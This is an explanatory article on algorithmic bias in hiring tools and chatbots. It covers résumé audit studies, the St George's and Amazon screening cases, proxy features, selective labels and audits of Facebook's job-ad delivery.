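# Bias in recruiting algorithms and racist behaviour in chatbots: causes, documented cases and remedies

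## What bias means in a recruiting tool and in a chatbot

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats different groups of people, when nothing relevant to the task justifies the difference. The term covers two quite different problems. Some of the software that employers use to advertise jobs, find candidates and rank applications has rated or reached applicants differently by sex, race or age. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental résumé scorer that marked down women's résumés. Some chatbots, which are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, have produced racist text in public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Recruiting software increasingly reads job applications with the same kind of language model that chatbots use.

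### From advertisement to offer

An office worker who wants a job as an administrative assistant has to learn that the job exists before she can apply. The employer pays a job board or a social network to show an advertisement, and the platform's software picks the users who will see it, often by predicting who will click. She will probably never know if the software passes her over.

Recruiters also search for candidates themselves. They type a job title and some skills into a database of profiles, and a program ranks the results. Someone on the tenth page is unlikely to get a message, however well she fits the job.

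Suppose she does see the advertisement and applies. Her form and résumé go into an applicant tracking system, a database that may also extract her job titles, dates and degrees and reject anyone who gives the wrong answer to a required question. Many employers add a screening tool, software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person decides. Employers often rent these systems. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), found that 83 of the 108 large companies they studied ran their hiring websites through an outside provider.

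At the interview stage she may take an online test or record answers on video for software to transcribe and score. If the employer wants to hire her, another program may suggest a salary. One language model can do several of these tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models read the same résumés, estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation.

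### How a scoring model and a chatbot learn

A conventional screening model learns from past examples. Each example pairs a list of features (years of experience, degree, words on the résumé) with a label, the outcome to predict, such as "was hired" or "clicked the advertisement". The simplest version multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Starting from arbitrary weights, the training program scores the past applicants, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The trained model then scores people whose outcomes are not yet known.

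A recruiting tool predicts the label it was trained on. If the label is "was hired", a high score means that the applicant resembles people whom earlier recruiters hired, which does not necessarily mean that she would do the job well. Deleting the column for sex or race does not guarantee unbiased scores, because another column, such as college or hobbies, can act as a proxy, a feature that is not a protected trait but is correlated with one.

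A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. Here the label is the next word, or fragment of a word, in an existing document, so developers can train on enormous quantities of writing without anyone labelling it by hand. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar and facts, along with whatever prejudice the documents contain. A pretrained model only continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model examples of good replies, or have people rate its replies and adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely.

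The company running a chatbot writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Many chatbots also fetch text when they reply, such as search results or recent social media posts. The model receives the system prompt, the fetched text and the conversation as a single input. Racist output can therefore come from the pretraining documents, the post-training, the system prompt, the fetched text or the user, and a remedy aimed at one of these may not fix the others.

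### An unequal decision and a hateful sentence

A biased recruiting tool makes unequal decisions about applicants, and a person can lose an interview as a result. A racist chatbot produces hateful or demeaning text about a group, which may insult anyone who reads it, including people who weren't part of the conversation.

The same language model can screen job applicants or chat about topics such as the weather or race, depending on its prompt. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, turned fourteen general-purpose models into résumé screeners with a system prompt of a few lines. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, read a job posting and one candidate's profile, and reply only "yes" or "no".

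A single screenshot can show that a chatbot gave a racist reply. Bias in a recruiting tool is harder to see, because one rejection of an applicant called Lakisha looks ordinary. Only a comparison of thousands of decisions can show that the tool accepts applicants called Emily more often. A company can therefore train a chatbot never to use a slur and still know nothing about how the underlying model ranks résumés.

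### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Much of the research on bias in decisions about people uses two concepts from US law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, sex, colour, religion or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without a sufficient job-related reason.

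Kline and colleagues illustrate both kinds of discrimination with cases from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In a disparate treatment case, staff at two branches of a retail chain told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In a disparate impact case, the agency sued a trucking company, alleging that its physical abilities test, which every applicant had to take, disadvantaged women.

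An employer can commit disparate treatment without disliking a group. If he passes over Black applicants because he believes that they are less productive on average, he is still treating them differently by race. This matters for software, which has no hostility but can easily use a group average as a predictor. A model that takes race as an input would be a plain case of disparate treatment, while one that rewards a proxy for race without taking race as an input looks more like disparate impact. Language models are hard to classify this way because nobody gives them a field marked "race", yet a name on the résumé may change their answer.

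### The measures

Four quantities recur in audits of hiring, whether the decisions come from people or from machines.

- Selection rate = applicants selected ÷ applicants considered, for one group.
- Impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.
- Callback gap = the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' rates of being invited to the next stage.
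- Four-fifths rule: an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. With a handful of applicants, chance alone can push the impact ratio below 0.8, and the guidelines allow that a smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. The result also depends on whether the rule is applied to each stage or to the whole process. If four successive stages each have an impact ratio of 0.9, every stage passes, but the process as a whole fails because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

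Gao and colleagues calculate the callback gap by subtracting the rate for Black names from the rate for White names, so a positive gap favours White applicants and a negative gap favours Black applicants. The sign matters because their fourteen models include gaps in both directions.

### What human recruiters do

Any claim about biased software needs a human baseline for comparison. The best evidence of human bias comes from the paired-résumé audit, which compares how employers respond to similarly qualified applicants who differ in a cue to race or sex, usually the name. Researchers send each employer different résumés, because identical ones would give the test away, and assign the names at random so that over thousands of applications the two groups have the same qualifications on average.

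The classic experiment is by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They took distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked in a street survey that people linked each name with the intended race. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name in each pair. The callback rate was 9.65% for résumés with White names and 6.45% for those with Black names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The callback gap is 3.20 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 6.45 ÷ 9.65 = 0.67, well below four-fifths. The often-repeated finding that White names receive 50% more callbacks comes from inverting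 this ratio (9.65 ÷ 6.45 = 1.50).

The racial gap in callbacks was wider among stronger résumés. The impact ratio was 0.73 for weaker résumés and 0.62 for stronger ones, because a better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for White applicants and only 0.51 for Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they counted only callbacks, so they could not say who would have got the job or at what wage. They also note that some employers may have missed the racial cue in the name, and that many Black Americans do not have a distinctive name.

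Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at the 108 companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different US county, and eight applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 23.0 ÷ 25.1 = 0.92, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Yet if employers had ignored the names, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10³² repetitions.

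| Experiment | White names | Black names | Callback gap | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, all résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points | 0.67 | fails |
| Same, weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 points | 0.73 | fails |
| Same, stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 points | 0.62 | fails |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 | passes |

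Much of the contrast between the two experiments comes from their different callback rates. Employers contacted applicants nearly three times as often in the later experiment, so a given percentage-point gap lowered the impact ratio less. If White applicants in the later experiment had received callbacks at the 2004 paper's rate of 9.65%, a gap of 2.1 points would have produced an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Readers need both the gap and the ratio, because an employer who passes the rule may still be treating people differently by race, and the law sets no 20% tolerance for disparate treatment.

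Later papers disagree about the size of the newer gap. Keita and colleagues quote 2.1 points, the original paper's main estimate, which adjusts for the other details that varied at random between applications. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points and describe it as a within-employer gap with employer-by-occupation fixed effects, meaning that it compares only applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. That adjustment should change little, since almost every employer received equal numbers of Black and White names, and the mean gap in the original paper's own breakdown by company and job title is still 1.96 points. Two other figures in that paper round to 1.6. One is the gap for a baseline applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé. The other is an average across companies from a statistical model that allows for some companies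 favouring Black applicants. Neither matches the description, so the origin of the 1.6 is uncertain and 2.1 is the safer number. The choice affects comparisons with machines. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, which is larger than the human gap if that gap is 1.6 points and practically equal to it if it is 2.1.

An average can also hide differences between companies and between types of job. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates in 2016 and 2017. The callback gap for Black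 men was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 in office and administrative support. In management, the callback rates of four groups were between 0.72 and 0.82 times that of White men. Pooled over all jobs, the corresponding ratio was about 0.87, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so the rule would not have flagged the problem.

Braun and colleagues argue that gaps widen where recruiters rely on subjective judgement and narrow where they can check something definite, such as a certificate or test result. In jobs with little room for judgement, adding a relevant internship or programming skills to a résumé narrowed the gap by about four points. In jobs with a lot of room for judgement, it made no difference to the gap. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing companies, with smaller racial gaps at those where callbacks came from a few central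 phone numbers. Both results lend some support to the hope that a consistent scoring rule would be fairer than recruiters' individual judgements, provided the rule does not reproduce the recruiters' old preferences.

It is hard to tell whether software was already shaping these human baselines. Kline and colleagues compared the outside providers behind the hiring websites and concluded that these platforms were not an important source of the differences between companies. They put the platforms' share of the variation at 0.1%, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point, because the standard deviations in their own tables (0.59 points across platforms, 1.85 across companies) imply about 10%, which is still modest. However, comparing platforms with one another cannot detect a bias that they all share.

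## Hiring models trained on past decisions

If developers derive a scoring rule from recruiters' past decisions, it will apply the recruiters' preferences to every new applicant.

### How a word gains or loses weight

Suppose a company has 10,000 old résumés for technical jobs, and its recruiters interviewed 1,000 of the applicants. Developers turn each résumé into a list of its words and label it "interviewed" or "rejected". The training program then compares how often each word occurs in the two groups.

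| Word | Among 1,000 interviewed | Among 9,000 rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 600 (60%) | 5,400 (60%) | 0 |
| executed | 150 (15%) | 850 (9.4%) | +0.46 |
| women's | 10 (1%) | 190 (2.1%) | −0.75 |

This simple kind of model calculates a word's weight by dividing the word's share among interviewed applicants by its share among rejected ones, then taking the natural logarithm. Even if the job requires Python, a programming language, the word "Python" gets a weight of zero because it is equally common in both groups.

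To score a new applicant, the program starts from −2.20, which corresponds to the overall interview rate of 10%, and adds the weights of the words on her résumé. It converts the total t into a probability with the formula eᵗ ÷ (1 + eᵗ). A résumé containing "Python" and "executed" scores 15%. If it also mentions a women's chess club, the score drops to 7.7%. Most real models estimate all the weights together, so words that usually occur together share the effect, but they learn from the same kind of difference.

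The weight is negative because recruiters interviewed only 10 of the 200 applicants with that word, or 5%, and the program learned from those decisions without being told anything about women. If the recruiters had interviewed 20, the usual 10%, the weight would have been zero.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

A program can copy human selectors without any machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing software to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and the other assessors chose whom to interview and wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between assessors.

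In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants. Lowry and Macpherson's BMJ editorial *A blot on the profession* (1988) reports a 90–95% correlation between the two sets of grades. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that women lost three points on average. These deductions are hard to interpret without the full scale of the scores, but Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 people would be equivalent to 12% of its interviews.

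The 1979 comparison could not have exposed the bias, because it used the assessors' grades as the standard. If the assessors were marking down foreign names, a program that ignored names would have matched their grades less closely. Lowry and Macpherson likewise write that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system.

Some staff later noticed that the program used names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and had only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission published its findings in February 1988. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of proceedings in Parliament, the school accepted the allegations as proven and had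 changed its procedures. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three of them.

Accounts differ over who at the school knew about the program's bias. In *Figure it out*, Younge (1995) reports that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element. According to the BMJ editorial, many of the staff did not know what was in the program, but those who did failed to report the bias.

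St George's was a clear case of disparate treatment, since the program sorted applicants by inferred race and subtracted points. Investigators could read the program's rules, but a model with thousands of learned weights is harder to inspect and may have no category for race or sex.

### Amazon's résumé scorer

Amazon's tool is the best-known example of a learned preference. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which was based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

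By their account, Amazon started the work in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The software was meant to search the web for promising candidates and review résumés. One of the five said the company hoped to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. Some of the five said the tool rated candidates from one to five stars, as shoppers rate products on Amazon's website.

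The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to common skills such as programming ("Python" in the table above). They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

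By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It edited the models to make them neutral to those particular terms, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified candidates, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said that a much reduced version was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

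Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems but said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant that no recruiter used the rating as a formal assessment. Dastin's report does not show whether a low rating ever kept a woman from getting an interview.

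The report also does not give the size of the penalty or the outcome that Amazon trained the model to predict. That outcome matters because a mostly male set of résumés does not by itself produce a penalty for women. If recruiters had accepted women at the same rate as men, a model predicting their decisions would have had no basis for marking down "women's", however few women had applied.

There are at least two plausible explanations for why Amazon's models disadvantaged women. Amazon may have trained them on hiring decisions that favoured men, which is how *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes the case. Or the models may have scored how closely candidates resembled past applicants or employees, so that words rare among those people counted against a candidate even if every past decision had been fair. In *Why Amazon's Automated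 Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman leans towards the second explanation and supposes that few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges. The Reuters report is compatible with both.

Evidence about tools that screened real applicants came later. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found racial disparities in 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms.

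### Deleting the sex column

Removing sex from the data leaves its proxies in place. A small invented example shows how much of the gap they can preserve.

An employer has records of 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, all equally qualified. Its recruiters interviewed 400 of the men and 200 of the women. Half of the women and a tenth of the men had listed dance as a hobby, which the recruiters ignored. The employer now deletes the sex column and trains a model to predict who got an interview, using only whether an applicant listed dance.

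| Hobby listed | Women (interviewed) | Men (interviewed) | Interview rate = model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance | 500 (100) | 100 (40) | 140 ÷ 600 = 23.3% |
| No dance | 500 (100) | 900 (360) | 460 ÷ 1,400 = 32.9% |

Deleting the gender column reduced the gap between men's and women's average scores from 20 percentage points to 3.8, which looks like a good result. The average is now 28.1% for women and 31.9% for men. The model gives dancers a lower score because most of them are women, and the recruiters interviewed fewer women.

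A small difference in average scores can become a large difference in selection when the employer uses the scores with a cut-off. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply again and there are 600 interviews to give. The model ranks all 1,400 non-dancers above all the dancers, so the employer draws the 600 at random from the non-dancers and gets about 386 men and 214 women. The impact ratio is 21.4 ÷ 38.6 = 0.56, hardly better than the recruiters' 0.50. Deleting the column still helped, because a model that kept it would have ranked every man above every woman and given all 600 interviews to men.

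### Why repairing one word leaves the others

Real résumés contain many proxies. Suppose the example has a second one, the word "volunteered", which also appears on half of the women's résumés and a tenth of the men's, independently of "dance". The gap in average scores widens from 3.8 to 6.7 points, because the two proxies together identify sex better than either does alone. The highest-scoring applicants are now the 1,060 people with neither proxy, 810 of them men. If the employer fills its 600 interviews from this group, the impact ratio is about 0.31, well below that of the biased recruiters. Deleting "dance" restores the single-proxy results, a gap of 3.8 points and an impact ratio of 0.56. Amazon attempted this kind of repair when it edited particular terms.

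Parasurama and Sedoc measured how many such clues résumés contain. They started with about 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. Because men and women often have different work histories, they paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree level and field of study, and similar skills and amount of experience. This left 174,000 résumés from each sex. They then trained models to guess the applicant's sex as they removed more and more of the text.

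Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model shown one résumé from each sex will pick out the woman's. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Removed from the résumés | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
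| The same items | BigBird, a language model for long documents | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

Removing hobbies, a standard example of a proxy, made almost no difference once the names and gendered words had gone. The more capable model did better than the simple one on the same censored text. Some of the clues were easy to understand, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women and "forklift" and "sergeant" for men. Others were matters of style that few editors would think to delete, such as "collaboratively" and "diligently" for women and "personally" and "aggressively" for men. The two verbs from the Amazon report, "executed" and "captured", are not among the twenty verbs most predictive of men in these data, so one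 company's list of banned words may not suit another.

Removing thousands of terms can also make a screening model less accurate. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a separate screening model to predict callbacks and found that it kept its accuracy until the AUROC for sex fell to about 0.7. Further deletions removed information that the screening model used to predict callbacks. The figure of 0.7 may also be too low, because they did not retrain the sex-guessing model after each round of deletions, and a retrained model might have predicted sex more accurately from the remaining terms.

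A model that can infer sex will not necessarily use it, but proxies for sex cause harm when the label is biased. In the dance example, the hobby would have had no effect on the scores if the recruiters had interviewed men and women at equal rates. Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much information about sex a résumé contains, but did not test whether their screening model favoured men.

### Biased labels

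Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, warn that predicting job performance may be no safer than predicting recruiters' decisions. A supervisor's rating is also a human judgement. Hours worked are easy to count, but they can differ between men and women because of responsibilities at home. If a workplace is hostile to women, their measured output may actually be lower there, and a model trained on it will predict that female applicants will do badly too.

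Even an employer that measures performance accurately can measure it only for the people it hired. If it rejected an excellent candidate, its records don't show the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows mathematically that the gap can push a model in either direction. In a simplified version, White and Black applicants with the same résumé are equally good. A tenth of each group would perform at each level from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. At the interview, a manager can tell each person's level but does not write it down. He hires White applicants at level 6 or above and Black applicants only at 9 or above. The employer then trains a model on race and résumé.

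| Label | Training examples | Prediction, White | Prediction, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Only people hired | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Was hired | All applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Performance, with rejected applicants counted as 0 | All applicants | 4.0 | 1.9 |

If the employer predicts the performance of the people it hired, the model favours Black applicants. The prejudiced manager hired only the very best Black applicants, so Black employees outperform White employees with the same résumé. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that the prediction for the disadvantaged group rises or stays the same as the manager becomes more prejudiced. With the other two labels, the model reproduces the prejudice because each rejection counts as evidence against the applicant. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe both as common ways to train screening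 algorithms.

Relying on bias reversal would be a mistake. The proof assumes that the employer measures performance without bias and that prejudiced managers hold the group they are prejudiced against to a higher standard. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical manager who instead feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. The women in his records would perform worse than typical female applicants, so a model trained on those records would underrate women. The employer could not easily tell from its own records which kind of manager it had. Rambachan and Roth also tested their result only in a simulation based on police searches in New York, so it remains theoretical for hiring.

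### Looking for the people wrongly rejected

St George's happened to see how some of the applicants it had undervalued turned out. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so it did not look like an institution with a problem. Younge explains that many of these students had come in through clearing, which fills vacant university places after exam results are released. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of its Caucasian ones. Candidates whom the program had marked down went on to get the grades. Employers have no equivalent of clearing and seldom learn what became of the people they rejected.

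Li and colleagues tried to estimate the missing outcomes using 88,666 applications to a large US company from 2016 to 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so interview results existed for only 4,892 applications. The researchers trained a conventional model on the interviewed applicants to predict who was hired, then had it choose as many people to interview as the recruiters had chosen.

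The model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2% and raised women's share from 34% to 41%. Training on the same records and label had opposite effects on two under-represented groups, so "biased data in, biased decisions out" is too simple a general rule. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of either change. The company's hiring teams decided who got an offer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that those decisions may be biased.

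The researchers estimated that 32% of the model's choices would have been hired, against 10% of the recruiters' choices. Most of the model's choices never had an interview, so the researchers based the 32% figure on interviewed applicants with similar résumés. It would be too high if the recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data did not capture. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been spotting hidden weaknesses, the applicants they let through should have done better at interview, but they did not. This is good evidence about borderline applicants, who got an interview or not depending on their recruiter, but much weaker evidence about people whom every recruiter would have rejected.

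Lenders have the same difficulty with loan applicants they refuse. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes their usual remedy, "reject inference", which fills in the missing repayment records by methods such as extrapolating from accepted borrowers. The filled-in records are still estimates. To see real outcomes, an employer has to interview some people its model would turn down. A few algorithms do this by selecting some applicants partly to learn about them.

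## What a recruiting algorithm is told to optimise

Biased past decisions can make a recruiting algorithm favour one group, and so can the measure its developers set it to maximise, even when the data is accurate and the employer wants to reach everyone. Advertising platforms usually maximise responses such as clicks, while screening tools usually maximise the predicted success of the people they select.

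### How a platform picks an audience

An employer who advertises a job on Facebook supplies a text, an image and a budget, and describes the people who may see the advertisement. The employer also chooses an objective, such as getting the most clicks or reaching the most people. Each time someone in that audience opens the site, the platform holds an auction among all the advertisements aimed at that person, usually bidding on the advertisers' behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

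Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose an employer will pay $2 per click on an advertisement for a warehouse job, and the platform correctly predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Leaving quality scores aside, showing the advertisement is worth 2.4 cents for a male user and 1.6 cents for a female user. If the best rival advertisement is worth 2 cents for everybody, the warehouse advertisement wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, rival advertisements vary in value between auctions, so the split is rarely this complete, but a modest difference in predicted click rates can still produce a very lopsided audience.

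Price can skew an advertisement's audience even if men and women are equally likely to click. When other advertisers bid more for women, a small budget reaches mostly men. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed this explanation after their advertisements for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although the women who saw them were more likely to click. Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested it in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones.

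### The 2019 and 2021 audits of Facebook

Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven types of job, linking each advertisement to real vacancies. They ran five versions for each job, each with a photograph of a White man, a White woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. Every version ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

Facebook reports the sex of an advertisement's viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore uploaded a list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters, whose race is on public record. They took White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race.

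The audience for the lumber job advertisements was 90% male and 72% White, while the audience for the janitor advertisements was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier advertisements and 75% Black for taxi company advertisements. All the advertisements were competing for the same people at the same time, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, and the content of the advertisements must have affected who saw them. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe their own advertisements, and that other lumber companies might reach a different audience.

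A platform could reply that it was looking for qualified people, and that more men than women have experience of lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to separate qualifications from other causes. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but whose employers or industries had very different proportions of women.

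| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, pizza (2% of drivers) | Instacart, groceries (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is presumably qualified to deliver groceries, so a platform that considered only qualifications would show advertisements for both jobs to the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran three such pairs of advertisements on three audiences each, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the advertisement for the company that already employed a larger share of women in the job was also shown to a larger share of women. For example, Instacart's advertisement for grocery delivery reached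 a larger share of women than Domino's advertisement for pizza delivery.

On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and only just. That is encouraging, but the test was not very sensitive. In one sales comparison, women made up 52% of the identifiable audience for the car dealer and 46% for the jeweller, but there were too few viewers to distinguish this six-point gap from chance.

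The employer's choice of objective also affected the skew. In the first round, the researchers asked Facebook for "conversions", meaning people likely to take an action such as applying. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps between paired advertisements narrowed, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. An employer who asks for likely applicants may therefore increase the skew without knowing it.

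### Whether the audience reflects real interest

If women are less interested in lumber work, showing them fewer lumber advertisements saves the employer money and spares them advertisements they would ignore. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites an argument by Baumann and colleagues that requiring a system to show advertisements equally to groups with different response rates makes it perform worse, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

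Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions to their advertisements had caused the skew. They took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them about 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square while the image file still contained the picture. When the advertisements could go to anyone in the United States, the audience was about 60% male for the hidden "male" pictures and about 45% male for the hidden "female" ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond. However, the experiment does not show that the predictions were wrong. Facebook might have learned from earlier advertisements that men and women respond differently to such pictures.

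The 2021 audit has a similar gap, because women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza even if they are qualified for both. Imana and colleagues respond that US law lets employers consider genuine occupational qualifications, and that a group's tendency to click is not one, even if using it makes the advertising more effective. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether employment discrimination law applies to advertising platforms.

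Even if groups really differ in their interest in a job, an auction can produce an audience more skewed than that difference justifies. In the warehouse example, if equal numbers of men and women are online, women make up 40% of the people who would click on the job, but no women see it. Interest also cannot explain Lambrecht and Tucker's result, in which the group more likely to click saw fewer advertisements.

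### Rulings against Meta and newer audits

Facebook's delivery system has changed since these audits. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case about discriminatory housing advertisements. It also volunteered to extend the resulting changes to job and credit advertisements (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an advertisement with those eligible to see it. If a group is underrepresented among the viewers, the system adjusts the bids to win more auctions for that group or fewer for the others.

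In a 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues found that Facebook's system worked much better for housing than for jobs. They tested it with an advertisement for a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women, and switched it on by declaring that the advertisement was about housing, employment or credit.

| Declared category | Black share of views |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
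| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

The researchers estimated that Black users received about 42% of the views available in the target audience, so the housing setting removed nearly all of the skew and the employment setting left most of it. The employment result comes from one advertisement, shown to three audiences, for something other than a job, so it does not measure the skew in advertisements for real vacancies. But it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where the settlement did not require one. Over 36 paired runs with various advertisements, the housing setting also reduced the average number of people reached by about 10%. According to the US Department of Justice, court oversight of the settlement was to run until 27 June 2026.

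European regulators have ruled on job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had posted real vacancies on Facebook in the UK without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the mechanic jobs and 75% of those who saw the pilot jobs, while women made up 95% for the nursery nurse jobs and 77% for the psychologist jobs. Tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, gave similar results, and the group complained to regulators in those two countries.

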